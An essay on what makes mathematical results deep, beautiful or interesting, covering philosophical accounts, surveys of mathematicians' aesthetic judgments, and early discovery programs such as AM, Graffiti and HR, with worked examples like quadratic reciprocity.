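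A proof can also use more theory than its theorem needs. D'Alessandro notes that set theory is deep by any reasonable standard, yet one can use it to prove 3 + 4 = 7. We could avoid this problem by counting only the steps that a theorem requires. Barkeshli and colleagues do this when they use "depth" to mean the smallest number of deductions that lead from the axioms to a statement. Once the axioms and rules are fixed, that number does not depend on anyone's opinion. But statements made by joining others with "and" occur at every depth, so a very deep statement in this sense can be worthless.

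Others judge a theorem's depth by the theory built on it. John Stillwell calls this foundational depth in the special issue, and distinguishes it from the historical depth of theorems whose proofs took generations of work. Szemerédi's theorem does well by this measure, since the regularity lemma from its proof became a central tool in computer science. But importance can fade. Results about conic sections, such as ellipses and parabolas, filled nineteenth-century textbooks until algebraic geometry absorbed them.

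Arana's last candidate is the discovery of order in chaos. He quotes Gowers's description of Szemerédi's theorem as a game in which you pick numbers from 1 to N and lose when your choices contain an arithmetic progression of, say, 23 terms. If N is large enough, you must lose before picking even 0.1 per cent of the numbers. The theorem assumes almost nothing about the chosen set, yet proves that it contains structure, so Arana suggests that a theorem might be deep if its conclusion describes much more order than its premises.

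This definition fits Szemerédi's theorem well, but it cannot cover every deep theorem. Andrew Wiles's work led to the theorem that every elliptic curve, a kind of cubic equation, arises from a modular form, a highly symmetric function. The Eichler–Shimura theorem goes the other way, from modular forms to elliptic curves. Arana considers both theorems deep, but for them to fit this definition, elliptic curves would have to be both much more and much less orderly than modular forms.

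### Whether depth is objective

Arana looks for an objective notion of depth, one that is precise, stable over time, and independent of human interests and limitations. None of these accounts meets all three criteria. In the special issue, Alasdair Urquhart doubted that there was a coherent notion of depth at all, although he also proposed studying it through the size and structure of proofs.

Cheng accepts that depth can change, because he treats it as a property of the research on a theorem rather than of the theorem itself. The criteria he proposes are influence on different scientific fields, fruitfulness, and the power to unite subjects. He calls all three necessary, but supports this by saying that he knows of no deep theorem that fails all three, which would also be true if every deep theorem met only one.

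The historian Jeremy Gray, whom D'Alessandro quotes, traces the word to Gauss's number theory and its reception. For Gray, a deep property is or was hidden, has significant organising power, and helps explain a large body of ideas. This seems the best of the definitions. It excludes long routine checks, which organise nothing, and the argument about k sets, which reveals nothing hidden. It can include the ancient theorem about the square root of 2, which was once hidden.

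Gray's definition makes depth partly relative, since a property must be hidden from someone, but it does not make depth a matter of opinion. Whether two subjects are linked is a mathematical fact, and whether anyone in 1790 knew of the link is a historical one. The philosopher Penelope Maddy similarly argues in *Defending the Axioms* (2011) that people's interests influence which questions they ask but do not determine which concepts are mathematically deep. Which bodies of ideas are worth organising remains an open question.

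A theorem can be valuable for reasons other than depth. Friedman (2014), in *Math Depth/Maddy*, values Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for the information it gives, regardless of how easy or deep its proof is. By this theorem, a consistent, computably axiomatized system that includes enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

### The Legendre symbol

Fruitfulness matters especially for definitions, which no proof can justify. Tappenden, in *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, argues that finding the right definition can be a real advance in knowledge. His main example is a piece of notation that Adrien-Marie Legendre introduced in 1798. For an odd prime p and a whole number a, the Legendre symbol (a/p), which is not a fraction, has three possible values:

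- It is 1 if p does not divide a and some square leaves the same remainder as a on division by p.
- It is −1 if no square does.
- It is 0 if p divides a.

For example, (5/11) = 1, because 4² = 16 leaves remainder 5 on division by 11. The only non-zero remainders that squares leave on division by 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, so (7/11) = −1. With this notation, quadratic reciprocity takes one line. For any two different odd primes p and q,

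(p/q) × (q/p) = (−1)^((p−1)/2 × (q−1)/2).

The right-hand side is −1 if both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, and 1 otherwise. For 5 and 11, the exponent is 2 × 5 = 10, so the two symbols must agree. Here (11/5) = 1, because 11 leaves remainder 1 on division by 5 and 1 is a square, and (5/11) = 1 as well. For 7 and 11, an example from Quanta Magazine, the exponent is 3 × 5 = 15, so the symbols must differ. Here (11/7) = 1, because 11 leaves remainder 4 on division by 7 and 4 is a square, while (7/11) = −1.

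The law can save a lot of searching. To find out whether any square leaves remainder 5 on division by the prime 1009, we can divide 1009 by 5 instead. The remainder is 4, which is a square, so some square does leave remainder 5 on division by 1009. Mathematicians find this surprising because remainders for different primes are usually independent. For example, knowing that a number is odd doesn't help us find its remainder on division by 3.

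Tappenden argues that whether the symbol is natural is a mathematical question, and that mathematicians have answered it. The symbol can look like a trick at first because it shortens the law by moving the separate cases into a definition, much as someone might "unify" two theories with the concept of being a milkshake or Saturn.

Part of the answer is that the symbol respects multiplication: (mn/p) = (m/p) × (n/p). For example, neither 2 nor 7 is the remainder of a square on division by 11, but their product, 14, leaves 3, which is. In symbols, (−1) × (−1) = 1. CTNT's *Background on Quadratic Reciprocity* (2024) explains that Gauss wrote 3 R 11 to mean that 3 is the remainder of a square on division by 11, and 6 N 11 to mean that 6 is not. This notation records the same facts, but its letters can't be multiplied. In 1858 Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet used a slightly more general version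 of Legendre's symbol to reduce the eight cases of Gauss's first proof to two.

The other part took much longer. Mathematicians looked for similar laws about cubes, fourth powers and higher powers. For fourth powers, Gauss had to extend the whole numbers to numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. In 1900 Hilbert made finding the most general reciprocity law the ninth problem on his list, and Emil Artin's reciprocity law later became the solution. Artin's law centres on a function called the Artin symbol. In the simplest case, with ordinary primes and the numbers obtained by adding one square root to the fractions, this function gives the Legendre symbol, so what had looked like a trick was a special case of something much more general.

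Such extensions can also change old definitions. Among the whole numbers, the school definition of a prime is equivalent to a second property, that whenever a prime divides a product, it divides one of the factors. The two are not equivalent among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where 6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). There 2 has no divisors except 1, 2 and their negatives, and it divides 6, but it divides neither factor. Number theorists chose the second property as the definition of "prime" because the most important facts about primes depend on it.

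### Concepts from proofs, axioms from consequences

Imre Lakatos describes in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) how a failed proof can produce a concept. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Leonhard Euler conjectured that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for every solid with flat faces. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof begins by removing one face and stretching the rest flat. But a picture frame with mitred joints has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0, so the conjecture is false for that solid.

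The students in Lakatos's imaginary classroom find that the proof fails for a picture frame because nobody can stretch the frame flat after removing a face. They then restrict the theorem to solids that can be stretched flat in this way. Lakatos calls the result a proof-generated concept. The students learn more than they would by simply declaring that the frame does not count, because the new concept gives a reason for excluding it. The concept still has to prove useful elsewhere.

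Proofs start from axioms, so mathematicians need other reasons to accept an axiom. In *What is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947), Gödel suggested that they could accept a new axiom of set theory for its consequences, even if the axiom was not self-evident, as physicists accept a theory. He gave special weight to consequences that mathematicians could also prove without the axiom, but only with longer proofs that were harder to find. Maddy calls such reasons extrinsic, as opposed to intrinsic reasons, which come from the concept of a set.

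The axiom of choice had extrinsic support of this kind. Under this axiom, one can select a member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for doing so. Tappenden recalls that its opponents repeatedly used it in their own proofs without noticing. But consequences alone cannot justify an axiom, because a contradictory axiom would prove everything in a few steps.

### Judging before the results are in

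In 1798 nobody could have defended Legendre's symbol by pointing to Artin's law. If a concept is fruitful because of what it leads to, mathematicians learn that it is fruitful only afterwards, but taste requires them to choose beforehand. The best reply to this problem is to treat fruitfulness as the outcome and taste as the ability to predict it from early signs. Legendre's symbol showed some of these signs almost at once, such as the rule for multiplying symbols. Tappenden notes that experience has taught mathematicians to trust such properties.

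Successful predictions are another early sign. Euler worked through examples and found that (5/p) = 1 exactly when p leaves remainder 1, 9, 11 or 19 on division by 20. From such patterns he conjectured a general rule that implies quadratic reciprocity, decades before Gauss proved it. If the property had been artificial, generalizing from examples would probably have led him to a false rule. But the Legendre symbol is a famous success, so it doesn't show how many concepts with equally good early signs led nowhere.

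Fruitfulness also depends on how many people work on an idea. Quadratic reciprocity has so many proofs partly because so many mathematicians looked for them, while few people look for the results a neglected concept could lead to. So it makes sense to compare results with the effort spent on them, and to give more weight to a concept that turns up where nobody was looking for it. Counting theorems may also miss important work. Corfield, in *Towards a Philosophy of Real Mathematics*, describes the worry that mathematicians value new results over the reorganisation of concepts.

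The hardest objection is that counting consequences assumes they matter. Every statement A has infinitely many consequences, including trivial ones such as "A and A". Tappenden's partial answer is that a consequence is significant if it helps answer a "why" question that mathematicians already care about. Arana concludes that such accounts can be objective only if values like interestingness are objective too.

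Gödel's emphasis on shorter proofs of known results partly escapes the circle, because people can measure how much shorter the proofs become. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest ranking theorems in a similar way. But shortening a proof is only as valuable as the proof itself. A notation that halved the length of the proofs that 541 is the 100th prime, that 547 is the 101st, and so on for every later prime would save an unlimited amount of text, but people would learn little about primes from it.

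## How far mathematicians agree in their judgments

The physicist Paul Dirac thought that mathematical beauty was the same in all countries and periods, unlike beauty in art or poetry. The mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota wrote that mathematicians agree about the beauty of a theorem just as they agree about its truth. If Dirac and Rota were right, a machine could learn to judge beauty from a handful of mathematicians. If every mathematician judged differently, it could learn only individual preferences. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tested claims of agreement by asking mathematicians to judge theorems, proofs and equations.

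### Eighty adjectives

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and then to rate how accurately 80 adjectives described it. Inglis and Aberdein used factor analysis to look for groups of adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. If people who call a proof ingenious also tend to call it striking, one underlying quality may explain both ratings.

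They found five groups, but discarded one because it consisted of words like "careless" and "flimsy", which hardly anyone applied to their chosen proof. They named the other four:

- Aesthetics includes "striking", "ingenious", "deep" and "beautiful".
- Intricacy includes "dense" and "difficult", with "simple" at the opposite end.
- Utility includes "practical", "informative" and "useful".
- Precision includes "careful", "meticulous" and "rigorous".

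This list is much shorter than Tao's 21 qualities, though the original five groups explained only 45 per cent of the variation in the ratings. "Deep" belonged mainly with the aesthetic words rather than with "difficult", which fits the view that a hard proof need not be deep. "Fruitful" belonged about equally to aesthetics and utility.

The correlation between "beautiful" and "simple" was only 0.08, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For "elegant" and "simple" it was 0.15. "Beautiful" correlated much more strongly with "elegant" (0.75), "enlightening" (0.57) and "deep" (0.53). Yet many mathematicians have linked beauty to simplicity, and Atiyah considered elegance and simplicity more or less the same thing. Inglis and Aberdein suggest this is because simple proofs are easier to remember, so they come to mind first as examples of beautiful ones. The examples in Hardy's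 *Apology*, such as Euclid's proof about primes, are short.

Since each participant chose a different proof, the survey shows how mathematicians use these words, but not whether two of them would use the same words for the same proof.

### One proof, 112 readers

In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) showed 112 mathematicians a proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem. The theorem is that, for any finite set of points in a plane that don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of the points.

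The proof starts with a line through at least two of the points and another of the points, P, that is not on the line, chosen so that the distance between them is as small as possible. If the line contained three or more of the points, at least two would be on the same side of the spot on the line nearest to P, counting a point exactly at that spot as on either side. Of these two, the one nearer the spot would be closer to the line through P and the farther one than P is to the original line, which contradicts the choice of the smallest distance. So the original line contains exactly two of the points.

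The proof comes from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, an anthology inspired by Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of perfect proofs. Its editors call this one "simply the best". The participants rated it on 20 adjectives, which gave each of the four qualities a score from 4 to 20. On aesthetics, 60 per cent scored it below the midpoint and 32 per cent above. Scores for the other qualities also varied widely. Fifty-one participants found the proof beautiful, precise and useful, 25 found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the remaining 36 gave it low scores for everything. Neither their research area nor their career stage reliably predicted their ratings.

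Participants who rated the proof highly on one aesthetic word tended to rate it highly on the others, so they were not answering at random. But ratings of a single proof cannot distinguish differences in taste from differences in strictness. If one mathematician scores every proof four points lower than another, the two will seem to disagree about this proof, even though they would rank any list of proofs in the same order.

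An earlier survey covered more results. *Are These the Most Beautiful?* (1990), by David Wells, reported how 68 readers of *The Mathematical Intelligencer* scored 24 theorems for beauty from 0 to 10. Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, came first, ahead of Euler's formula for solids and the infinity of primes. The lowest score went to an identity by Srinivasa Ramanujan about the number of ways to write a whole number as a sum. Hardy had said he would pick this formula from all of Ramanujan's work. Some readers marked theorems down for lacking a simple proof, while others marked theorems down for being too simple. Wells concluded that the idea of general agreement was "at best grossly oversimplified", but he thought his survey was too small and crude to settle the matter.

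### Choosing between two equations

In *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023) asked participants to compare equations instead of scoring them, which removed the problem of some people scoring more strictly than others. The participants were 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British mathematics undergraduates. Each saw 20 random pairs from a set of 20 equations and chose the more beautiful equation in each.

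The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the chance that someone prefers one equation to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first equation's score minus the second's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If the first equation scores 1 point higher, it is 73 per cent.

All three groups ranked Euler's identity first. To measure agreement within each group, Sa and colleagues repeatedly drew two random sets of 12 people and compared the scores from each set. The average correlation was 0.72 for both groups of mathematicians and 0.70 for the undergraduates. The British mathematicians' scores correlated at 0.85 with the Chinese mathematicians' scores and at 0.78 with the undergraduates'.

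The correlation between the two countries is about as high as we would expect if there were no national difference in taste. If two sets of 12 people correlate at 0.72, two sets of 24 from the same population should correlate at about 0.84, because averaging over more people removes more of the noise. But with only 20 equations, the estimate of the correlation between the countries is imprecise (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 0.94), and the two groups ranked some equations differently. The British mathematicians ranked the rule that e^x is its own derivative fifth, while the Chinese mathematicians ranked it sixteenth.

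Agreement was only slightly lower for proofs. When 31 British mathematicians compared eight proofs, the correlation was 0.64, and Euclid's proof about primes came first. So the earlier disagreement probably didn't arise only because proofs are harder to judge than equations. Differences in strictness are a plausible explanation, but to be sure, the same people would have to judge the same proofs by both methods, as Sa and colleagues recommend.

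Their result on simplicity also differs from the earlier one. Shorter equations scored higher among the British mathematicians and undergraduates, though the effect was not statistically significant among the Chinese mathematicians. But equation length is a crude measure of simplicity, and a short equation can have a very complicated proof.

The high correlations are between averages, in which individual preferences partly cancel out. The scores suggest much less agreement between individuals. According to the model, a British mathematician would choose Euler's identity over the lowest-ranked equation about 98 per cent of the time. But they would choose Stokes's theorem, which the group ranked second, over Pythagoras's theorem, ranked fourth, only 59 per cent of the time.

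### Equations in a brain scanner

Some of this inconsistency comes from people changing their own judgments. The 20 equations came from a list of 60 used in *The experience of mathematical beauty and its neural correlates* (Zeki, Romaya and colleagues, 2014). Fifteen young mathematicians in London rated each of the 60 from −5 (ugly) to 5 (beautiful). About two weeks later they rated them again in a brain scanner, as ugly, neutral or beautiful. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.61. Most changes were small, but three equations that had received a 5 were later rated ugly. The coarser second scale probably lowered the correlation, so it is only a rough measure of how stable people's judgments are.

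The scans showed that activity in part of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, rose with the beauty rating, even after the team accounted for how well participants said they understood each equation. The same team had previously linked this area to beauty in music and pictures. The new result is some evidence that mathematicians who call an equation beautiful are describing a feeling, not just saying that they understand it. But the area also responds to other kinds of pleasure and reward, and a scan of someone's reaction cannot show whether the reaction is correct.

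### How reputation affects judgment

Despite these differences, Dirac and Rota may have thought that mathematicians agreed partly because mathematicians rarely judge well-known work without knowing what others think of it. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?* (2020), Inglis and Aberdein tested the effect of such knowledge with the Sylvester–Gallai proof, analysing 194 responses from a new sample. Half the participants saw a note saying that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Pure mathematicians who saw the note gave the proof an average of 12.7 for aesthetics, compared with 10.6 from those who did not. The note made no clear difference to applied mathematicians, perhaps because fewer of them knew about Erdős's book. It also had no clear effect on ratings of intricacy, precision or utility.

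The verdicts of prize committees are hard to use as evidence that mathematicians agree. Nine of the first eleven citations for the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, described the winner or their work as deep. But committee members discuss the candidates, so a joint decision does not show that they would have reached it separately. People who read the citation then know the verdict before they form their own. Committee members' private ratings from before any discussion would be better evidence.

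Referees usually start by working alone, but their main task is to decide whether a proof is correct, and mathematicians do not always agree even on that. Inglis and Aberdein cite earlier experiments in which mathematicians differed considerably over whether an argument was valid. They suggest that social influence may hide such differences too in ordinary professional life.

### Beautiful but unimportant

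Mathematicians can agree about a result's beauty and still disagree about its importance, because importance depends on other qualities too. In the survey of 80 adjectives, "beautiful" had a correlation of only 0.32 with "useful" and 0.06 with "practical". The equation that the London mathematicians most consistently rated ugly was Ramanujan's series for 1/π, but each term of the series adds about eight correct digits, which makes it valuable for calculating π.

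Two mathematicians can agree on how beautiful and useful two results are and still rank them differently. Suppose both rate result A at 9 for beauty and 3 for usefulness, and result B at 4 for beauty and 8 for usefulness. If the first gives beauty 70 per cent of the weight, A scores higher, by 7.2 to 5.2. If the second gives usefulness 70 per cent, B scores higher, by 6.8 to 4.8. Gowers's problem solvers and theory builders may disagree about what to work on for a similar reason, which a single overall rating from each of them would not show.

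Importance also depends partly on later work, so two people with identical tastes can disagree because they expect different things to happen.

### Shared taste and shared training

A judgment can be widely shared without being objective, because people can all make the same mistake. They can also disagree about a question that has a right answer. Inglis and Aberdein doubt that the distinction between agreement and objectivity matters much for beauty, since it is hard to see how a proof could be beautiful if no mathematician found it so. They therefore ask whether judgments are intersubjective, meaning that the community broadly shares them. Gangloff similarly cautions that agreement within one culture about what is interesting may only reflect what its members have learned to value together.

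Training seems to increase agreement. In *The role of expertise in the aesthetic evaluation of mathematical equations* (2021), Hayn-Leichsenring, Vartanian and Chatterjee had 20 mathematics undergraduates and 20 other students sort 64 equations by aesthetic appeal. The mathematics students agreed with each other more than the other students did, and both groups preferred equations they already knew. Training may help people notice beauty that is really there, or it may teach them which equations to admire. Many mathematics students, for example, will have heard that Euler's identity is beautiful long before anyone asks their opinion of it.

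How highly people rate a proof may depend more on whether they feel they understand it than on whether they actually do. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis (2025) found that undergraduates who said they understood a proof tended to rate it more highly, but their ratings were almost unrelated to their scores on two tests of understanding.

The agreement between British and Chinese mathematicians does not settle the question either. Sa and colleagues argue that the two mathematical cultures differ, citing Wu Wen-Tsun, who promoted an algorithmic style he considered essentially Chinese. But mathematicians in both countries learn much of the same modern mathematics, including several of the equations in the study, and the researchers did not measure how familiar each equation was. Unfamiliar results would be a better test, especially if the judges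 came from different traditions and did not know the results' reputations.

### What a machine could match

Since people's judgments are noisy, even a perfect model of their shared taste would not predict them perfectly. Suppose a machine could predict exactly how British mathematicians as a whole would score the 20 equations. Its scores would still correlate at only about 0.85 with the average from any 12 of those mathematicians, since two such averages correlate at 0.72 and the best possible correlation is the square root of that. It would predict individuals less well. Under the Bradley–Terry model, always picking the equation with the higher group score would match a single mathematician's choice in only about 70 per cent of random pairs. A machine that reached 70 per cent would therefore be nearly as accurate as the group's scores allow, though it might do better by also learning each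 person's preferences.

Ratings of interest can be similarly consistent. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to rate how interesting school contest problems were, and the average ratings from two halves of the group correlated at about 0.85. But the problems included "What is 28 + 13?", and agreement is easier when some of the choices are obvious. Research mathematicians choosing between two serious open problems might agree much less.

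These limits apply only to a machine that imitates people's opinions. If a machine instead predicts which conjectures will lead to new mathematics, later events can show that it was right and the experts were wrong. A machine trained on average opinion might be worse at this than some individuals. It would probably have advised Gowers against spending months on R(k), the problem about acquaintances.

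## Early programs with hand-written rules of interest

A program that picks its own topics needs a standard for choosing among them before the results are known. Between the mid-1970s and about 2000, programmers wrote such standards by hand, as rules about which concepts and conjectures deserved attention. These programs had no language models and did not learn from the mathematical literature. But because the programmers had to spell out every criterion, we can see exactly why a program pursued one idea and dropped another.

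### AM's agenda

Lenat's doctoral thesis at Stanford, *AM* (1976), described a program of the same name. The program started with 242 heuristics, or rules of thumb, and 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, equality and the union of two sets. The concepts did not include number or proof. Each concept was a form with about 25 slots, most of them blank at first, for its definition, examples, generalisations, worth and so on.

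All AM did was fill in or check these slots, creating new concepts along the way. A list called the agenda held the possible tasks, each with one or more reasons for doing it, and the rule that proposed a reason also gave it a rating. AM always took the task with the highest priority. For reasons rated R₁, R₂ and so on, the priority was

√(R₁² + R₂² + …)/1000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C),

where A, F and C were the worths of the action, the slot and the concept, and the first factor could not exceed 1. In Lenat's example, the task is to check examples of primes, and four reasons have ratings of 200, 300, 200 and 500. The first factor is 0.648. With worths of 100, 700 and 800 the second is 630, so the priority is 408. This number also determined how long AM could spend on the task, in this case about 41 seconds.

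The formula was a first guess, and its details mattered little. AM's ratings of interest depended mostly on the individual rules. When Lenat gave all 115 starting concepts the same worth, AM made largely the same discoveries in the same order, though each took about three times as long. But when he ranked tasks only by how many reasons they had, tasks with several poor reasons outranked tasks with one or two good ones.

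### From equality to primes

One of AM's rules was to try weakening any condition that was rarely met. When AM tested 244 random pairs of lists for equality, only two pairs passed, so it added the task of generalising equality, with a rating of 3 × 242/2 = 363. One result was the relation "has the same length as". Another rule then put lists into a standard form by replacing every item with the same symbol, which made any two lists of the same length identical. A list of five such symbols can stand for the number 5, and Lenat named the new concept "Numbers".

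AM arrived at multiplication in four different ways, which raised the worth it assigned to multiplication, and it inverted multiplication to get factors. It found the primes using a rule for finding inputs with extreme outputs. AM applied this rule to the operation that lists a number's divisors, and picked out the numbers with zero, one, two or three divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes. AM then conjectured that every number factors into primes in only one way, and it arrived at Goldbach's conjecture by restricting addition to primes.

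At the opposite extreme, AM found numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12. Lenat "knew" that primes were far more valuable and disliked how much time AM spent on these numbers. But the rules kept rating them highly, and he developed a small theory about them, then learned that Ramanujan had defined them in 1915. In this case the rules' ratings were a better guide than Lenat's own judgment. He counted two such moments of insight, and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection".

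Lenat thought that 130 of the about 200 concepts AM created were reasonable to explore and that about two dozen were significant. The failures included the set of even primes and the composition of composition with itself, an operation that needed other operations as inputs and had almost no use.

### Why AM stalled

AM could create concepts but hardly any rules about them. The further it got from sets, the more it had to rely on rules general enough to apply to any object. Heuristic rules are hard to write for a subject that nobody has explored yet, because they are what Lenat called "compiled hindsight".

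Haase partly rebuilt AM and, in *Discovery Systems* (1987), identified a more specific fault. The rule that produced numbers could recognise only a few simple ways of altering lists, and the lists of identical symbols had no structure left for it to work on. AM used the rule only once. Haase argued that a discovery program will get stuck unless it can feed its new concepts back into the process that made them.

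AM's discovery of arithmetic also depended on the concepts it started with. When Lenat removed equality, AM never reached numbers and instead produced boring results about different kinds of lists.

People disagree about how much of AM's taste was Lenat's own. Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000), in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, say that AM relied heavily on its user, who could steer it by naming a concept. Of the 43 rules for judging a concept's interest, 33 based it on the interest of something else, so a little encouragement from the user could have a large effect. But according to Lenat's thesis, the reported discoveries all came from runs without guidance, and steering would only have made them two or three times faster. Still, Lenat knew the mathematics that AM might find when he wrote the rules, and he added some of them to correct particular faults.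 He recognized the danger that a rule could simply encode the discovery it led to.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna criticised AM's methods and the accuracy of Lenat's account of them. They questioned how the rules in the thesis corresponded to the code. Lenat conceded that he had merged many of the rules, leaving about 150 pieces of code, some of them very large. The merging made it hard to switch off one rule and measure how much it contributed.

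*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) offers another explanation for AM's success. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, and made new concepts by slightly changing those programs. Lisp is so closely related to mathematics that these changes often produced something meaningful. For example, two lists are equal if both are empty, or if both are non-empty and their first items are equal and the rest of one equals the rest of the other. Deleting the condition about first items from this definition leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length. This change led AM to numbers. The explanation is a substantial concession, because it means that some of AM's apparent taste came from its programming language.

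Lenat's next program, EURISKO, treated its own rules as concepts that it could modify. It had some success outside mathematics. The journalist George Johnson reported that it won the 1981 tournament of the war game Traveller using a fleet it had designed with some help from Lenat. But small changes to a heuristic written in Lisp rarely produced a useful one. As Haase describes the lesson, a program's notation has to fit its subject closely enough that a small change in the notation makes a sensible change in the meaning.

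### Graffiti and the dalmatian rule

Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, a program from the 1980s, had the much narrower task of conjecturing inequalities between graph invariants. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by links, and an invariant is a number that doesn't depend on how we draw or label the graph. Fajtlowicz supplied invariants that already interested graph theorists.

Too many inequalities hold for any small collection of graphs, so Graffiti filtered them with what Fajtlowicz called the dalmatian heuristic. Graffiti kept a new upper bound only if it held for every stored graph and, for at least one of them, was lower than every earlier bound on the same invariant.

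Suppose the program has stored a triangle, a star with three arms, and a path of four points. It is searching for upper bounds on the independence number, which is the size of the largest set of points with no links between them. It already has one bound, the number of points minus the smallest degree, where a point's degree is its number of links. The matching number is the largest number of links that share no endpoints.

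| | Triangle | Star | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence number | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Existing bound: points minus smallest degree | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Candidate: points minus 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Candidate: matching number | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Candidate: points minus matching number | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Candidate: largest degree | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The first candidate is true for all three graphs but never improves on the existing bound, so the program discards it. The second is false for the star. The third is true for all three graphs and improves the path's bound from 3 to 2, so the program keeps it. After that, the fourth doesn't improve the bound for any of the graphs.

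If the program had tried the fourth candidate before the third, it would have wrongly kept the fourth and discarded the third, which is a theorem. The fourth is false for a path of five points, which has independence number 3 but largest degree 2. Once someone adds that path to the collection, the program rejects the false bound and can restore the true one. This is why counterexamples were so valuable to Graffiti. To save time, Fajtlowicz stored only graphs that had refuted an earlier conjecture.

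The filter ensures that a conjecture adds information about the stored graphs, but not that anyone will care about it. To find conjectures that people would care about, Fajtlowicz chose the invariants, removed conjectures he could easily prove, and sent promising ones to graph theorists. Graph theorists find bounds useful because many invariants take a long time to compute. By 2000, Colton and colleagues had counted more than 60 papers about Graffiti's conjectures. In one, Fan Chung proved that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never more than its independence number.

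Randy Davila's TxGraffiti, a successor begun in 2017, also uses the dalmatian rule. One of its conjectures makes the second candidate in the table true by restricting it to regular graphs, in which every point has the same number of links, r, and r is at least 1. To prove this, take any set of points with no links between them. Any s of these points have rs links in total, all leading outside the set. Each outside point has only r links, so these rs links reach at least s outside points. By a theorem of Philip Hall, we can therefore pair every point in the set with a different outside point linked to it. These pairs form a matching as large as the set. Yair Caro, Davila and Ryan Pepper later proved a version for all graphs, which says that the smallest degree times the independence number is at most the largest degree times the matching number. For the star, both sides equal 3.

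### HR's scores

In the late 1990s Simon Colton and colleagues at Edinburgh built HR, which Colton named after Hardy and Ramanujan. Like AM, it invented concepts, but it also sent its conjectures to the theorem prover Otter. If Otter failed, the program MACE searched for a counterexample.

HR stored each concept as a table of examples and made new tables from old ones with ten production rules. A single concept could lead to about twenty others, and any two could combine into a third, so HR always built on the concept with the best score. The score was a weighted sum of measures, with weights chosen by the user. They included:

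- Parsimony, which was higher for concepts with smaller tables.
- Novelty, which was higher if few earlier concepts had sorted the examples into the same groups. "Is a square" and "has an odd number of divisors" sort the whole numbers identically, so the second to appear would score lower.
- Simplicity, which was higher if fewer earlier concepts had gone into the construction.

Another common measure, applicability, depends on how many of the stored examples a concept or conjecture is relevant to.

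When two concepts had the same table, HR conjectured that they were equivalent. It measured how surprising the conjecture was by taking all the concepts used to build the two and finding the share used in only one of them. If one was built from A, B and C and the other from A and D, three of the four were used in only one, so the score was 3/4. Conjectures with high scores then raised the scores of the concepts in them.

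HR's best-known concept is the refactorable number, a whole number that is divisible by the number of its divisors. The first few are 1, 2, 8, 9 and 12. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. The definition leads quickly to small theorems, such as that every odd refactorable number is a square. The number of divisors must be odd because it divides an odd number, and only squares have an odd number of divisors. Robert Kennedy and Curtis Cooper had already defined these numbers in 1990, under another name, but Colton and colleagues believed that 13 other sequences from HR were new.

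Colton, Bundy and Walsh report in *Automatic Invention of Integer Sequences* that the Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences accepted 17 of HR's sequences. This shows that an editor thought them worth recording, but the dozens of papers mathematicians have written trying to settle Graffiti's conjectures are stronger evidence of interest.

### What the rules captured

Colton and colleagues compared AM, Graffiti and HR with two other programs, one for graph theory and one for plane geometry. They found six recurring reasons to call a concept or conjecture interesting: it fits the known examples, is new, is surprising, applies to a suitable number of cases, is simple enough to understand, or helps with a task the user has set. Some of these resemble what mathematicians say they value. HR's surprise score is a crude version of the idea that deep results link distant subjects, and AM favoured concepts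 it had reached by several routes.

But the scores depended on how a program happened to build its concepts. HR could rate an equivalence as surprising merely because one of the definitions was roundabout. The same fact could also count for or against a concept. Colton and colleagues point out that one program might drop the even primes because it could find only one example, while another might keep them because it could conjecture that 2 is the only one. Someone had to decide which rule took priority, and the answer could differ between subjects.

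Mishra and colleagues say that large sets of hand-coded heuristics made such programs hard to extend and adapt to new fields. Lenat did adapt AM to plane geometry by giving it about twenty concepts from the field and no new rules, and it arrived at congruent and similar triangles. But by his own count, AM got only one level beyond the starting concepts. To go further, it needed rules suited to its new concepts, and only a person who already knew what was worth finding there could write them.

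Graffiti avoided this problem by leaving most judgments of taste to people. It had the least freedom of the three programs and influenced mathematicians the most. Fajtlowicz chose quantities that they already wanted to understand, so even a simple filter could find questions worth their time. AM and HR had to evaluate new concepts that nobody had yet asked about. Later programs tried to do this by computing a measure of interest from proofs or learning one from experience.

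## Measures of interest computed from proofs and from a system's own learning

One way to value a new lemma without asking anyone's opinion is to measure its compression gain, the total length saved across a body of proofs when a lemma or definition is added. Suppose nine proofs in a library repeat the same 12-line argument, which takes up 108 lines in all. Stating the argument once as a lemma takes 2 lines for the statement, 12 for the proof and 9 for the citations, one in each of the original proofs. That makes 23 lines, so the compression gain is 85 lines.

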